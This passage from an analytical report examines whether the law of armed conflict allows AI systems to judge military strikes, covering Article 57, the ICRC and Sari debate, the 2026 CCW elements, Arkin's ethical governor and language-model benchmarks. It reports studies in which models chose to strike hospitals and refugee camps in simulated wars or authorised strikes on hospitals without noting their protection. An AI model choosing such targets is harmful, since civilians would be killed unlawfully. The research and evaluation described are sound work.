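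At dawn, a launcher fires from beside the block of flats and will be gone in three minutes, so the commander has no time for a ten-minute review. The law does not require one. Article 82 of the Protocol obliges states to have legal advisers available "when necessary", not to have a lawyer clear every shot. The commander knows the ground and can judge the strike herself, even in a hurry. She knows that the launcher is military because it is firing at her soldiers. If she reasonably expects that the harm to the residents will not be excessive, she may fire back. If she expects excessive harm, she may not, even though some of her soldiers will probably die.

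The law is less clear about what she should do if she cannot tell how many people are in the flats. The ICRC's study of customary law sets out a duty to do everything feasible to assess whether the harm would be excessive. If she has done that and is still unsure whether the attack would be proportionate, the Protocol has no rule that resolves the doubt in favour of the civilians. It has such rules only for doubt about who or what the target is.

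### When the target may be civilian

Under Article 50(1), a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52(3) contains a similar presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house, a school or a place of worship. If in doubt, the attacker must presume that the enemy is not using them for military action. This presumption covers the workshop in the invented case but not a tank.

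A proposal is not necessarily doubtful, and therefore off limits, just because no one has reviewed it. Nor should doubt be treated as only a state of mind, because a commander could then avoid it by not reading the files. The judges in the Galić case instead looked at the attacker's grounds. They held that a person may be attacked only if it is reasonable to believe, on the information available, that he is a combatant, and they treated objects in the same way. The United Kingdom's declaration on Article 50 is more favourable to the attacker. It limits the presumption of civilian status to cases where substantial doubt remains after an assessment, and denies that the presumption overrides a commander's duty to protect her troops.

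The Galić reading helps the case for delegation because the system's output is information. If the commander had good reason to think that the system almost never mistakes farm machinery for a tank, the commander might reasonably believe, based on its output, that the 90 targets in open country are military.

The 100 buildings and vehicles are harder. If the system is right about 95 percent of them, about five are civilian, and the commander does not know which five. No treaty sets the probability at which doubt begins, and lawyers could argue about whether 5 percent is enough. But a ten-minute review might well find some of the five, and she has people who can do it, so her duty to verify rules out approving these strikes at ten o'clock, whether or not the presumption does. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to the 38 people, because a civilian who fired on her soldiers last week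 may have regained his protection since, and the file may contain nothing more recent.

The usefulness of the presumptions depends on the search for information that comes before them. Article 52(3) names schools, but it did not bind the United States. Even if it had, a reviewer who consulted only the outdated target database would have had no reason for doubt about the school at Minab.

### Effects that no one can limit, and strikes that no one is watching

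Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those using a method or means of combat whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. This gives the commander little reason to reject the 228 proposals as a group, because each involves an ordinary bomb with a known blast radius and its own aiming point. Article 51(5)(a) prohibits bombardment that treats several separate military objectives in a town as one. Her single act of approval resembles this only loosely, because the article concerns where the bombs fall, not how many orders a commander signs at once.

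The prohibition matters more for autonomous weapons. Suppose the commander released twenty loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until their sensors find a match, over the town for six hours to look for any vehicle carrying a bundle of tubes. A rocket launcher would match, but a plumber's van might too, so the targets would depend on who happened to drive past. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that opaque systems, such as those whose functioning can change through machine learning after activation, are potentially indiscriminate by nature, because their users cannot predict or explain what they will do. "Potentially" seems right, because a commander could limit such a weapon's effects without understanding its reasoning if she confined it to a stretch of sea where only enemy warships sail, though she could not do so over a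 town.

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack under Article 57(2)(b) depends on what "becomes apparent", and nothing can become apparent to anyone when nobody is watching. If the workshop had been one of the 228, the drone's camera might have recorded the school bus at 13:55 without anyone seeing it. The commander cannot escape the duty by arranging not to look, because Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians. But she need not keep a drone over every tank, because here too the law requires only what is feasible.

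A machine can watch for some of the signs that an attack should be called off. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that homes in on radars, breaks off its dive if the radar stops transmitting, according to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The Protocol does not require a person to make a legal judgment before an army refrains from attacking, so software that can only call off strikes is much easier to defend in law than software that approves them. Commanders still have reason to be careful with such software, because a mistaken cancellation may get soldiers killed.

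Opponents of machine judgment sometimes appeal to the Martens clause, which appears in Article 1(2) of the Protocol. Under the clause, people in cases that no treaty covers remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". An army therefore can't justify handing its judgments to a machine just because no treaty forbids it. But it is hard to derive a ban from the clause, because the Protocol already covers attacks in some detail and there is no agreed way to find out what the public conscience dictates.

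### Whether the law requires a human judge

None of these rules permits an attack merely because no human can judge it. The machine's supporters can still argue that its judgment meets the conditions, but they could be right in law only if Article 57 does not reserve that judgment to people.

Both sides accept that the duties fall on people. An earlier summary by the chair of the CCW expert group, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*, listed as a possible point of consensus that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not machines". The two sides disagree about whether those who have the duties must also judge the attacks themselves.

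In the ICRC's view, the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions presuppose human judgment about the particular context, and the people who plan, decide upon or execute an attack cannot delegate the determination that it is lawful. Once an autonomous weapon is active, its user does not know what it will strike, or exactly when and where. The user must therefore be satisfied beforehand that every possible strike would be lawful throughout the area and period of operation, allowing for any reasonably foreseeable change. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits on targets, places and times.

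Armies today mostly use such weapons within limits close to these. According to the ICRC, the weapons are typically aimed at missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. The ICRC's paper does not address decision-support systems, but the commander at the river plainly decides upon attacks. If people cannot delegate deciding whether an attack is lawful to a weapon, it is hard to see why they could delegate it to software that writes a list.

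Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, disputes the ICRC's reading. His *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) divides the duty to verify a target into four parts. The attacker must gather information, assess its reliability, decide whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirm that the object about to be struck is the one that was classified. Sari calls this last part individuation. In a shorter piece for the Lieber Institute, he writes that knowing rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that a given object is a launcher and not an ice-cream van.

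With the Harpy, people decide in advance that active enemy radars are military objectives, assemble a library of their signals and set how close a match must be. The weapon gathers the signals, assesses the match and picks out the radar it will hit. No person can do the individuation before launch, because at that point there is no particular radar to classify. Sari builds three objections to the ICRC on this:

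- The ICRC lets machines do technical tasks but reserves legal determinations to people, and verification does not divide that neatly. Matching a signal to a library is partly a factual task and partly a legal one.
- The duty concerns the particular object under attack, so nobody can complete it at activation, when that object is still unknown.
- The ICRC itself holds that attackers must go on gathering and assessing information during an attack where feasible. If the attack begins at activation, something must do this afterwards, and in a weapon that selects its own targets it is the machine.

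He concludes that the duty to verify does not require humans to carry out these activities. If a person had to make every legal determination before activation, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. A few commentators accept that result, but the ICRC does not, since it would ban only unpredictable and anti-personnel systems and restrict the rest.

The ICRC has a reasonable reply, at least for radars. A commander can judge a whole class of strikes in advance. She can decide that any radar of the listed types transmitting in a particular valley between noon and two is a military objective, and that no civilians are near enough for a strike to hurt them. If she is right, every correct match is a lawful target. Sari could answer that the matching is still part of verification, which is true because a wrong match hits something else, but a person has made all the evaluative choices.

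The commander could not write such a rule for the workshop, because whether that strike is lawful depends on whether two launchers are inside this morning, how many mechanics are with them, and how much destroying the launchers would help the crossing. Sari's argument shows that a machine may find and confirm a target, but not that it may decide how many deaths destroying the target would justify. He also reports wide agreement that current systems cannot make such judgments.

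The words "those who plan or decide upon an attack" identify whom the duty binds, but by themselves they do not fix how those people reach a decision. A taxpayer who must file a correct return may let software do the sums, but a company director who must be satisfied that the accounts give a fair picture has to form that view himself. Verification looks more like the taxpayer's duty, and proportionality more like the director's. Even so, Article 57 refers to harm that "may be expected" without saying that the commander must be the one to expect it. The ICRC's reading is therefore plausible for proportionality, but it rests more on what the drafters assumed than on what they wrote.

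### What states accept

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets American policy on autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the directive's latest update to January 2023, and Sari still cited that version in August 2026. Its central requirement is that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The word "appropriate" allows very little human involvement at the moment of firing if people have exercised their judgment earlier, in designing the weapon or deciding where to send it. The directive counts a weapon as autonomous only if it both selects and engages targets. A bill before the U.S. Congress, S. 4697, would also count a weapon that does only one of these, or that only identifies targets.

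The directive is a policy, and the Pentagon could change it without changing its view of the law. The department's Law of War Manual states that the rules on attacks bind persons and do not require a weapon to make legal determinations. Like the ICRC, the manual leaves the law to human beings, but it does not add that a person must judge each strike. An army that activates a weapon on good grounds may therefore have done all that the manual requires.

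Russia is more explicit about wanting discretion. Its delegate told a preparatory committee in September 2026 that human control is important for ensuring compliance with IHL but that states should decide its forms and methods, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia also sees no convincing case for new restrictions.

Several other states want human judgment but resist requiring a person to supervise the weapon throughout its operation. In a session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel's delegate argued that people can exercise judgment through the weapon's design, its operating parameters, and the planning and activation of a mission. Singapore's delegate objected to a proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgment throughout the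 weapon's operation, because in air defence they may have only seconds. The British delegate read Article 57 as requiring judgments about expected effects and military advantage, and thought it critical that humans make them, though some of the controls that carry them out need not be human.

In the same session, the ICRC's delegate said that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. The ICRC and Israel are fairly close on this point, but they differ over how tightly people must restrict a weapon in advance for their earlier judgment to count as a judgment about the strike that follows.

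### The elements adopted in September 2026

The expert group met formally for 30 days over three years to work on the elements. The UN's disarmament office lists the group's final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026). Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September, a day after the official adoption date, because the chair had proposed on Friday evening to stop the clock.

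The adopted elements require control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, and specify how people exercise them, according to the chair's presentation to the preparatory committee. They also require that people can understand the use of the weapon and its anticipated effects. The word order was disputed. The July draft used the phrase "human judgement and control". The chair reversed the order to "control and human judgment" during the last session, and used the new order when he presented the report. Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase might suggest continuous human control over the system. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to put "human" before both nouns, presumably because "control" on its own could include control by software.

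The same statement lists what the July draft contained on this point:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess compliance with legal obligations and ethical considerations;
- restrictions on scale, types of target, time, space and the number of engagements;
- assurances that only a human can change the system's targets and mission parameters;
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the system.

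States cut a lot from the draft before adopting the report. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia and the United States were among those that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final text no longer refers to the design and development of the weapons, to ethical considerations, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also covers only international humanitarian law, while the draft covered international law in general.

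The loss of those four technical terms matters for the dispute over delegation because Sari, in his piece for the Lieber Institute, had used them as the threshold for handing a task to a machine. Under that threshold, the operator must be able to anticipate how the system will perform the task and account afterwards for how it did. The requirement that people understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects covers part of this, but it does not obviously require anyone to be able to explain a particular strike.

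Two protections that the ICRC wanted were already gone from the July draft. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank remains military wherever it goes, but a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by the afternoon. A weapon with a stored profile of the bus may not detect the change.

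The elements do not settle whether a human must perform the legal assessment. A June 2026 version had required a chain of command "including ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari thought this could mean either that a person must answer for the assessment or that a person must carry it out, and he found only the first meaning defensible. States could disagree in a similar way about the adopted requirement of human judgment, since those that accepted it understand judgment so differently.

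Before the adoption, according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate stated that the text's references to control and human judgment set no legal standard beyond existing IHL and should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase. In Türkiye's view, the word "must" in the text restates whatever obligations each state already has. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it did not accept that these formulations reflect settled customary law. The chair also recorded understandings, but only about which weapons the text covers. Under those understandings, coverage depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, and a particular enemy formation that people have identified does not count as a mere category of targets.

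The elements would not apply to the commander's 240 proposals, even if she approved them all without reading them, because her system only makes suggestions. Article 57 would still bind her.

### The vote and the Review Conference

In 2025 the UN General Assembly called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a further resolution. The ICRC described it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument, according to A News. Fewer states supported opening treaty talks within the CCW. Human Rights Watch counted 76 in September, 70 of them parties to the Convention. Those 70 were a majority of the parties, but under the consensus rule a majority cannot impose a treaty there.

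The Seventh Review Conference ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026 with a compromise. The parties gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the parties chose the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate". It also cites a report by the Swiss broadcaster RTS that most countries supported a binding agreement and that the United States and Russia opposed one. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate one.

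A supporter of the Martens clause could cite the 163 states as evidence of the public conscience. But their vote is ambiguous. States that call for new rules may be conceding that the existing ones contain no ban, or they may want to state more clearly what they think the law already requires, as the ICRC does with some of its proposals. Until the experts finish, the binding law remains as it was before the conference, and states still disagree about whether it requires a human to judge an attack.

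This disagreement affects few of the decisions that the commander at the river faces now. On either reading, she could lawfully approve most of the 90 strikes in open country after a quick look, or perhaps after less if she knew that the system was reliable. Neither reading allows her to approve the strikes on the 100 buildings and vehicles or the 38 people at ten o'clock, because her staff can still check those targets. The readings differ if the checks become truly infeasible. On the ICRC's view, she must then not attack any target that nobody has judged. On the other view, she may rely on the system if she has good grounds for believing that its outputs satisfy the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. So far her only grounds are a score of 71 that nobody can check and an estimate of civilian deaths that left out three mechanics.

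## Testing a machine's targeting decisions against the law

Someone would have to show that the system applies the law correctly before the commander at the river could rely on it for a strike that nobody has time to review. Engineers would need to put the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions into a form software can use, and testers would need a way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

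### Arkin's ethical governor

*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) presented a prototype of the engineering part, with support from the US Army Research Office. The prototype places a separate program, the governor, between the software that controls an armed robot and the robot's weapons. The governor is named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The control software can propose an attack, but the robot fires only if the governor permits it.

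Each legal rule becomes a constraint, which consists of a plain description, a note of where the rule comes from, and a logical condition that software can test. For cultural property the condition is

*TargetDiscriminated* AND *TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark*

meaning that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty and that the target is near a cultural landmark. If both parts are true, the robot must not attack. Constraints from the laws of war sit in a long-term memory that nobody can change without a special two-key permission. Rules of engagement, which are the orders on when troops may use force in a particular mission, sit in a short-term memory.

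The robot's sensors supply the facts. For each possible target they give a class, such as combatant, and a degree of certainty λ. The governor compares λ with a threshold τ that people set before the mission. It allows the attack only if all of the following hold:

1. The certainty is high enough (λ ≥ τ).
2. No prohibition applies.
3. At least one order obliges the robot to attack, for example an order to engage enemy convoys.
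4. The expected civilian harm is acceptable for a target of this importance.

A lawful target is therefore not enough to make the robot fire, because it also needs an order.

To estimate the civilian harm, the governor takes the most effective weapon and searches through the positions from which the robot could release it. It discards any position that would break a prohibition, works out the casualties and damage for the rest, and keeps the least harmful. It then looks up the result in a table:

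| Military necessity | No civilian harm | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 or 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

If the harm is too high, the governor tries a less effective weapon and searches again. If it has no more weapons to try, it vetoes the attack, and the robot resumes its mission. The governor also reports which constraint caused the veto, so that the planning software or a human commander can choose another course.

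The team ran the prototype on a simulated drone. In one scenario the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral and its control software proposed to attack them, but the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor rejected a bomb release that would have damaged the hospital and found one that spared both buildings, though it might have killed the people in the taxi.

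An engineer can check the governor's logic completely, since the same inputs always produce the same output through rules that anyone can read. But the rules may still misstate the law. For example, the description of the cultural constraint forbids attacks on cultural property, while its logical condition forbids attacks on anything *near* such property. Under the law, soldiers beside a cemetery can generally still be attacked, and damage to the graves counts as incidental harm, which must not be excessive. This error makes the robot more cautious than the law requires, but a rule could just as easily be written that makes it less cautious.

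The table is more troubling. The team called the table's values purely hypothetical, so someone would have to replace them with real ones and then rate every target. The ratings were inconsistent even in the demonstration. The report puts the military necessity of the enemy units at level 2, which it calls relatively low, but later describes the necessity of targets in the same area as moderate. A move from level 2 to level 3 would make medium harm acceptable. If seven deaths count as medium harm, the workshop strike would be forbidden at level 2 and permitted at level 3. The two reasonable commanders disagree about whether to allow that strike, and the governor would apply whichever answer a programmer had chosen.

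According to Communications of the ACM, it was unclear when, if ever, the Pentagon would use Arkin's system. The prototype did not address the hardest factual problem, which was telling fighters from civilians. The team assumed that a machine could do this accurately, and acknowledged that this was a major assumption.

### Why an accurate system can flag mostly civilians

Suppose a system observes 10,000 people in a town, of whom 200, or 2 percent, are fighters. It flags 190 of the fighters (95 percent) and wrongly flags 196 of the 9,800 civilians (2 percent). Only 190 of the 386 people flagged, or about 49 percent, are fighters.

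Let *p* be the share of fighters in the population, *s* the share of fighters that the system flags, and *f* the share of civilians that it wrongly flags. The share of flagged people who really are fighters is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The result depends heavily on *p*, which is a property of the town, not the software. If 20 percent of the people were fighters, the same system would produce a list that was 92 percent fighters. An army therefore cannot assume that a system tested on a trench line, where nearly everyone is a soldier, will produce as reliable a list in a city.

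A single accuracy figure does not show any of this. The system in the example classifies 9,794 of the 10,000 people correctly, so its manufacturer could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 97.9 percent, but a system that never flagged anyone would score 98 percent. The error rate of about 10 percent that officers reported for Lavender is also hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to everyone in Gaza or only to the people on the list.

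To make the list 95 percent fighters, engineers would have to cut the share of civilians wrongly flagged from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, or from 196 people to about 10. A second check with the same error rates would leave about 181 fighters and 4 civilians on the list if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. They are unlikely to be independent, because a man who delivers food to the front may resemble a fighter in both the drone footage and the phone records.

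A person on the original list is more likely to be a civilian than a fighter. Under the Galić test, the flag alone could not make it reasonable to believe he is a combatant, though it may be a good reason to watch him more closely. The commander would want to know these figures before trusting the system with any of the 38 proposals that concern individuals. Testers could measure them in an exercise, where they know who is playing which part, but in a war they may never find out whether someone who was killed was a fighter.

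### Casualty estimates and thresholds

Armies already use computer programs to estimate collateral damage, meaning incidental harm to civilians and their property. These programs do roughly the same kind of calculation as the adviser did for the workshop.

Testers can check these estimates against later counts of the dead. If the system predicts 4.0 civilian deaths for each of 100 strikes and investigators later count 700 dead civilians, it has been undercounting civilians. The check works only if investigators go to the sites, count the dead and classify them correctly. If they recorded the three mechanics as fighters, as the system did, the estimate for the workshop would look right.

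Armies often set a threshold for expected civilian deaths. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes the American version, the non-combatant casualty value. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a strike expected to kill 30 civilians was classed as high in collateral damage and needed approval from the secretary of defense or the president. In Afghanistan in 2008, the figure for urban strikes was reportedly 35. The thresholds varied with the theatre, the period and the mission. These figures come from leaked documents and testimony, since armies usually keep their rules of engagement secret.

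Such a threshold determines who must approve a strike, and as Drinkall notes, it is not a legal standard. In the earlier notation, a strike passes if *H* ≤ *c*, where *c* is a fixed number such as 30. The threshold does not include the military advantage, *A*. An attack expected to kill 29 civilians to destroy one empty truck would have passed the Iraq threshold, though it would surely be unlawful. An attack that stopped a missile strike on a city might be lawful even if it was expected to kill 31 civilians and so exceeded the threshold.

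The threshold also treats very different risks alike. An estimate of 4.0 deaths may mean that four people will almost certainly die, or that the strike has a 10 percent chance of collapsing a building and killing all 40 people inside.

If the commander's headquarters had a threshold of five, she could approve the strike on the workshop herself under the system's estimate, but would have to refer it to her superior under the adviser's estimate of 7.0. A more senior officer would therefore see the case only if the software had counted the mechanics as civilians.

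### The view that only performance matters

One might object that if an army using the machine kills fewer civilians than an army relying on people, the machine protects civilians better, however it reaches its decisions. Arkin hoped for such a result. He aimed to build a robot that followed the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do, and he pointed out that a robot need not fire to save itself. It could wait for better evidence of who was in an approaching car, when a frightened soldier might shoot.

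In *Artificial Intelligence Effecting Human Decisions to Kill* (2019), Schuller, a US Marine Corps officer, defends a more limited version. He thinks that lawyers should evaluate an AI weapon more by its effects than by the process behind them, and that the standard should lie between human performance and perfection. But he also insists that evaluating the lawfulness of force is a human task, and that people must be able to predict whether a weapon will comply with the law. Its ability to comply depends partly on whether people can express its goals in numbers. "Do not kill more than five civilians" is such a goal, if the system can recognise a civilian, but "do the right thing" is not. One weapon he considers suitable is an unmanned submarine that hunts enemy submarines, because military targets are comparatively simple to distinguish from civilians at sea.

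Schuller argues that commanders' disagreement about proportionality does not make an objective standard impossible. In his view, they just cannot agree where to draw the line, and armies had no pressing need to draw one while people made the decisions. He may be right that an army could settle on a line, but that line would be a policy, like the threshold of 30 in Iraq, and the tests would measure how well the machine followed that policy.

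The legal scholar Taylor Woodcock argued in 2023 that software which recommends whether an attack is proportionate is unfit for the purpose, however often its answers seem right. She gave three reasons:

- Proportionality depends on the circumstances of one attack, while machine learning predicts from correlations in past data.
- Excessiveness is a matter of quality. What counts as reasonable comes from the training, experience and shared understanding of commanders, and no quantity in the data corresponds to it.
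- The assessment involves valuing human life, and people can do this because they are themselves sentient and mortal.

Her appeal to context has weakened somewhat since 2023. A language model can read the file on the workshop, including the intercepted call and the hour at which the mechanics go home, without reducing it to a few variables. It may still handle the file badly, but testing can check for that. Her point about quality applies more clearly to a score of 71 than to a written assessment. The appeal to mortality concerns whether a machine can judge at all, which a test of its answers would not settle.

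Woodcock also objects to asking whether AI can comply with the law "better" than people, because doing so treats the law as if only effects counted. The objection is partly right, since even an attack that kills nobody can be unlawful. But effects matter a great deal to the ten people in the house next to the workshop, and anyone who refused a machine that demonstrably halved civilian deaths would need a strong argument.

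Her objection is hardest to answer when someone tries to design the demonstration. A count of dead civilians cannot measure compliance with the proportionality rule, because an army that never attacked would score perfectly. Testers would also have to measure what each attack achieved and decide how many deaths that was worth, which means supplying the missing coefficient *k*. The performance standard therefore works for identifying a submarine or predicting deaths, and for cases so clear that everyone agrees on the answer. In the workshop case, no one can score the machine without first siding with one of the two commanders.

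### What language models know about the law

Arkin's governor needed a programmer to write every rule. A language model's training data already includes the rules, and the model can answer questions about how they apply. Davidovic reports that companies are building, testing or selling agents based on such models for managing the battlefield.

The easiest test is whether a model refuses an openly illegal request. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave eight models 322 prompts asking for violations of IHL, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most refused more than 90 percent of the prompts, and the best refused more than 98 percent. However, the requests were overt, and models may refuse less reliably in long conversations or when someone disguises the request. The workshop proposal would easily pass such a test because it contains no obviously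 illegal request.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models' knowledge of American military rules with 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, the rules of engagement and professional ethics. The best of 21 models, most of them from earlier generations, answered 95.4 percent correctly. One question describes an attack that is likely to kill 15 civilians and offers a significant military advantage. A model earns the point by choosing the answer that restates the rules on proportionality and precautions, without having to decide whether 15 deaths *are* excessive. Another question concerns the paperwork for a senior officer's financial disclosure. Passing this test does not qualify anyone to approve a strike, though it would be alarming if an adviser failed it.

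### Drinkall's simulated wars

Drinkall studied which targets models choose when nobody asks them about the law. In each simulation, the same model ran six fictional nations in an air conflict. In each of 14 turns, every nation chose three actions from a list of 30, and another program summarised the results for the next turn. Fifteen of the actions were strikes: five on military targets such as an airbase, five on "dual-use" targets that serve both soldiers and civilians, such as a bridge or a power station, and five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, divided equally between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

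He used four measures. The civilian target rate and the dual-use target rate are the average number of strikes per simulation on each kind of target. The other two measures estimate civilian harm. For these, he gave each civilian and dual-use target a fixed number of expected deaths, averaged from three historical attacks. A bridge counted as 5 deaths, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210. The mean simulated casualty value is the average across all strikes on these targets, and the maximum value is the average of the worst strike in each simulation.

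| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any civilian strike | 66.7% | about a third | 16.7% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

All three models attacked civilian targets in some simulations, with little difference between regions. The average expected deaths per dual-use or civilian strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Each type of target had a fixed value, so the increase means that the models moved towards targets where more civilians would die.

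The breach rates of 16.7 to 66.7 percent are the share of simulations in which any of the six nations struck a civilian target at least once in 14 turns. Such strikes were a small share of all decisions. The worst model averaged 3.47 per simulation, or about 1.4 percent of the 252 decisions possible if every nation used all its actions. But the strikes could be concentrated in a few simulations. Gemini-2.5 attacked civilian targets in only 5 of its 30 simulations, with about 27 strikes across those 5. An army that tested a model in only a few simulations might therefore see no civilian strikes, and then see many in a war.

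The list given to the models also labelled hospitals as hospitals. Drinkall's simulations therefore show that the models would choose unlawful targets, but do not test whether a model can recognise a hospital in a photograph. The dual-use figures are not in themselves evidence of illegality, since an attack on a bridge is often lawful.

Drinkall acknowledges several limits. Half the actions on the list are strikes, which may encourage aggression. The casualty values are crude and don't account for warnings or the time of day. He had no human players for comparison. With 30 simulations per model, he could not reliably distinguish GPT-4o from either of the other two models on civilian strikes. He tested public models, not versions adapted for military use, and newer models have since replaced all three.

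### Newer models and harder cases

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models in January and February 2026. They built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked each model to act as the commander and write its own plan. The scenarios included human shields, cultural sites and military targets next to protected buildings. A model's compliance score is the share of legal constraints that its plans met.

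| Model | Compliance score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% |
| Three large open models | 75.6–82.2% |
| Three small models that run on a laptop | 31.0–38.5% |

The small models matter because a drone may have no connection to a data centre. They took about 30 seconds per decision, which would be fast enough for the launcher at dawn. However, they often authorised strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. When Li and colleagues compressed one to make it run faster, its compliance fell from 31.0 to 7.5 percent.

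Disproportionate force made up 38 percent of all violations, more than any other kind. The best models rarely made gross mistakes, but they sometimes misjudged proportionality when an attack had several competing aims. Those that could reason step by step before answering performed better when they did so, by 3.8 percentage points on average.

Contradictory reports caused more trouble. When Li and colleagues replaced 40 percent of the information with them, Claude Opus 4.6's score for decision quality fell from 0.84 to 0.48. The score measures tactics, not legality, but it fell because the models tended to follow one report and ignore the contradiction, which is worrying for the duty to verify.

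The best model scored 92 percent for compliance with the principle of proportionality. Three experts in military law had turned the principle into checklists based on earlier cases. Three of the nine language models under test then marked all the plans against the checklists by majority vote, including their own. The score measures how far a model's plans satisfied the checklists according to those three models, and doesn't establish that the best model gets proportionality right most of the time.

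Li and colleagues compared the marking on 27 scenarios with the verdicts of human experts. With the checklists, five models matched the experts 88.9 percent of the time on average. Without them, when the models had to judge for themselves whether a plan was lawful, the figure fell to 71.1 percent, and they judged unlawful a fifth of the plans that the experts considered lawful. The sample is small, but this side experiment is closer than the main one to what the commander would ask of a machine, because she has no checklist for the workshop. Even with checklists, individual markers disagreed with the experts in about one case in nine, so the few points between the leading models may mean little.

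### Comparison with human decisions

None of these scores shows that machines are worse than people. People deliberately shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo, and human mistakes contributed to the strike on the school at Minab. In a 2006 survey by the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team, about one in ten American soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating civilians or damaging property when it was not necessary. A machine does not take revenge for a dead friend, so Arkin's hope that it might commit fewer such crimes is reasonable.

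However, the evidence on humans does not provide a rate to compare with the 92 percent. Courts and inquiries examine the attacks that went wrong or caused outrage, and nobody counts the lawful decisions. The survey covered conduct on the ground, not the choice of targets at a headquarters. Drinkall cites a wargame in which language models and national security experts made different choices, including about how aggressive to be, but a model that differs from the experts is not necessarily wrong.

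Software also repeats its errors more consistently than human advisers do. One tired adviser may overlook the mechanics at the workshop, while another, reading a similar file, asks who works there. If the software treats everyone who repairs military vehicles as a fighter, it will underestimate civilian deaths at every workshop among the 240 proposals. But once someone notices the mistake, engineers can correct it everywhere at once.

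Researchers could in principle compare the system fairly with officers by giving both the same files under the same time limit and having military lawyers mark the answers without knowing who or what produced them. They would have to leave out the files on which the lawyers disagreed, since those have no agreed answer. The test could still include the tank standing alone in a field, but probably not the workshop, because the lawyers would probably disagree about it.

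## Trusting decisions that people cannot check

Researchers can leave the workshop out of a test, but the system will still propose to bomb it. A commander who approves that strike without reviewing it needs a reason to trust the system that does not depend on anyone having checked that particular output. Patients rely on this kind of reason when they take a tablet whose chemistry they cannot check, knowing that thousands of people took it in trials and few came to harm. The commander might similarly rely on the system's track record, its explanations, its behavior in tests, or another AI system that checks its work.

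Sometimes the only obstacle to checking is time. Nobody can confirm within the hour that both launchers are in the workshop, but a patrol might find out next week whether they were there. A track record can include only outputs that someone eventually checks, so it can't include the score of 71, which nobody can ever confirm.

### What a clean track record proves

Suppose testers give the system *n* cases with known right answers, and it makes no errors. If its true error rate is *p*, and an error in one case does not make an error in another more likely, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers can reject, with 95 percent confidence, any error rate that would produce a clean run less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate they cannot reject is the solution of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which for large *n* is roughly

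*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that the system errs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, the testers therefore need about 3,000 cases without a single error. If it makes one error along the way, they need about 4,700.

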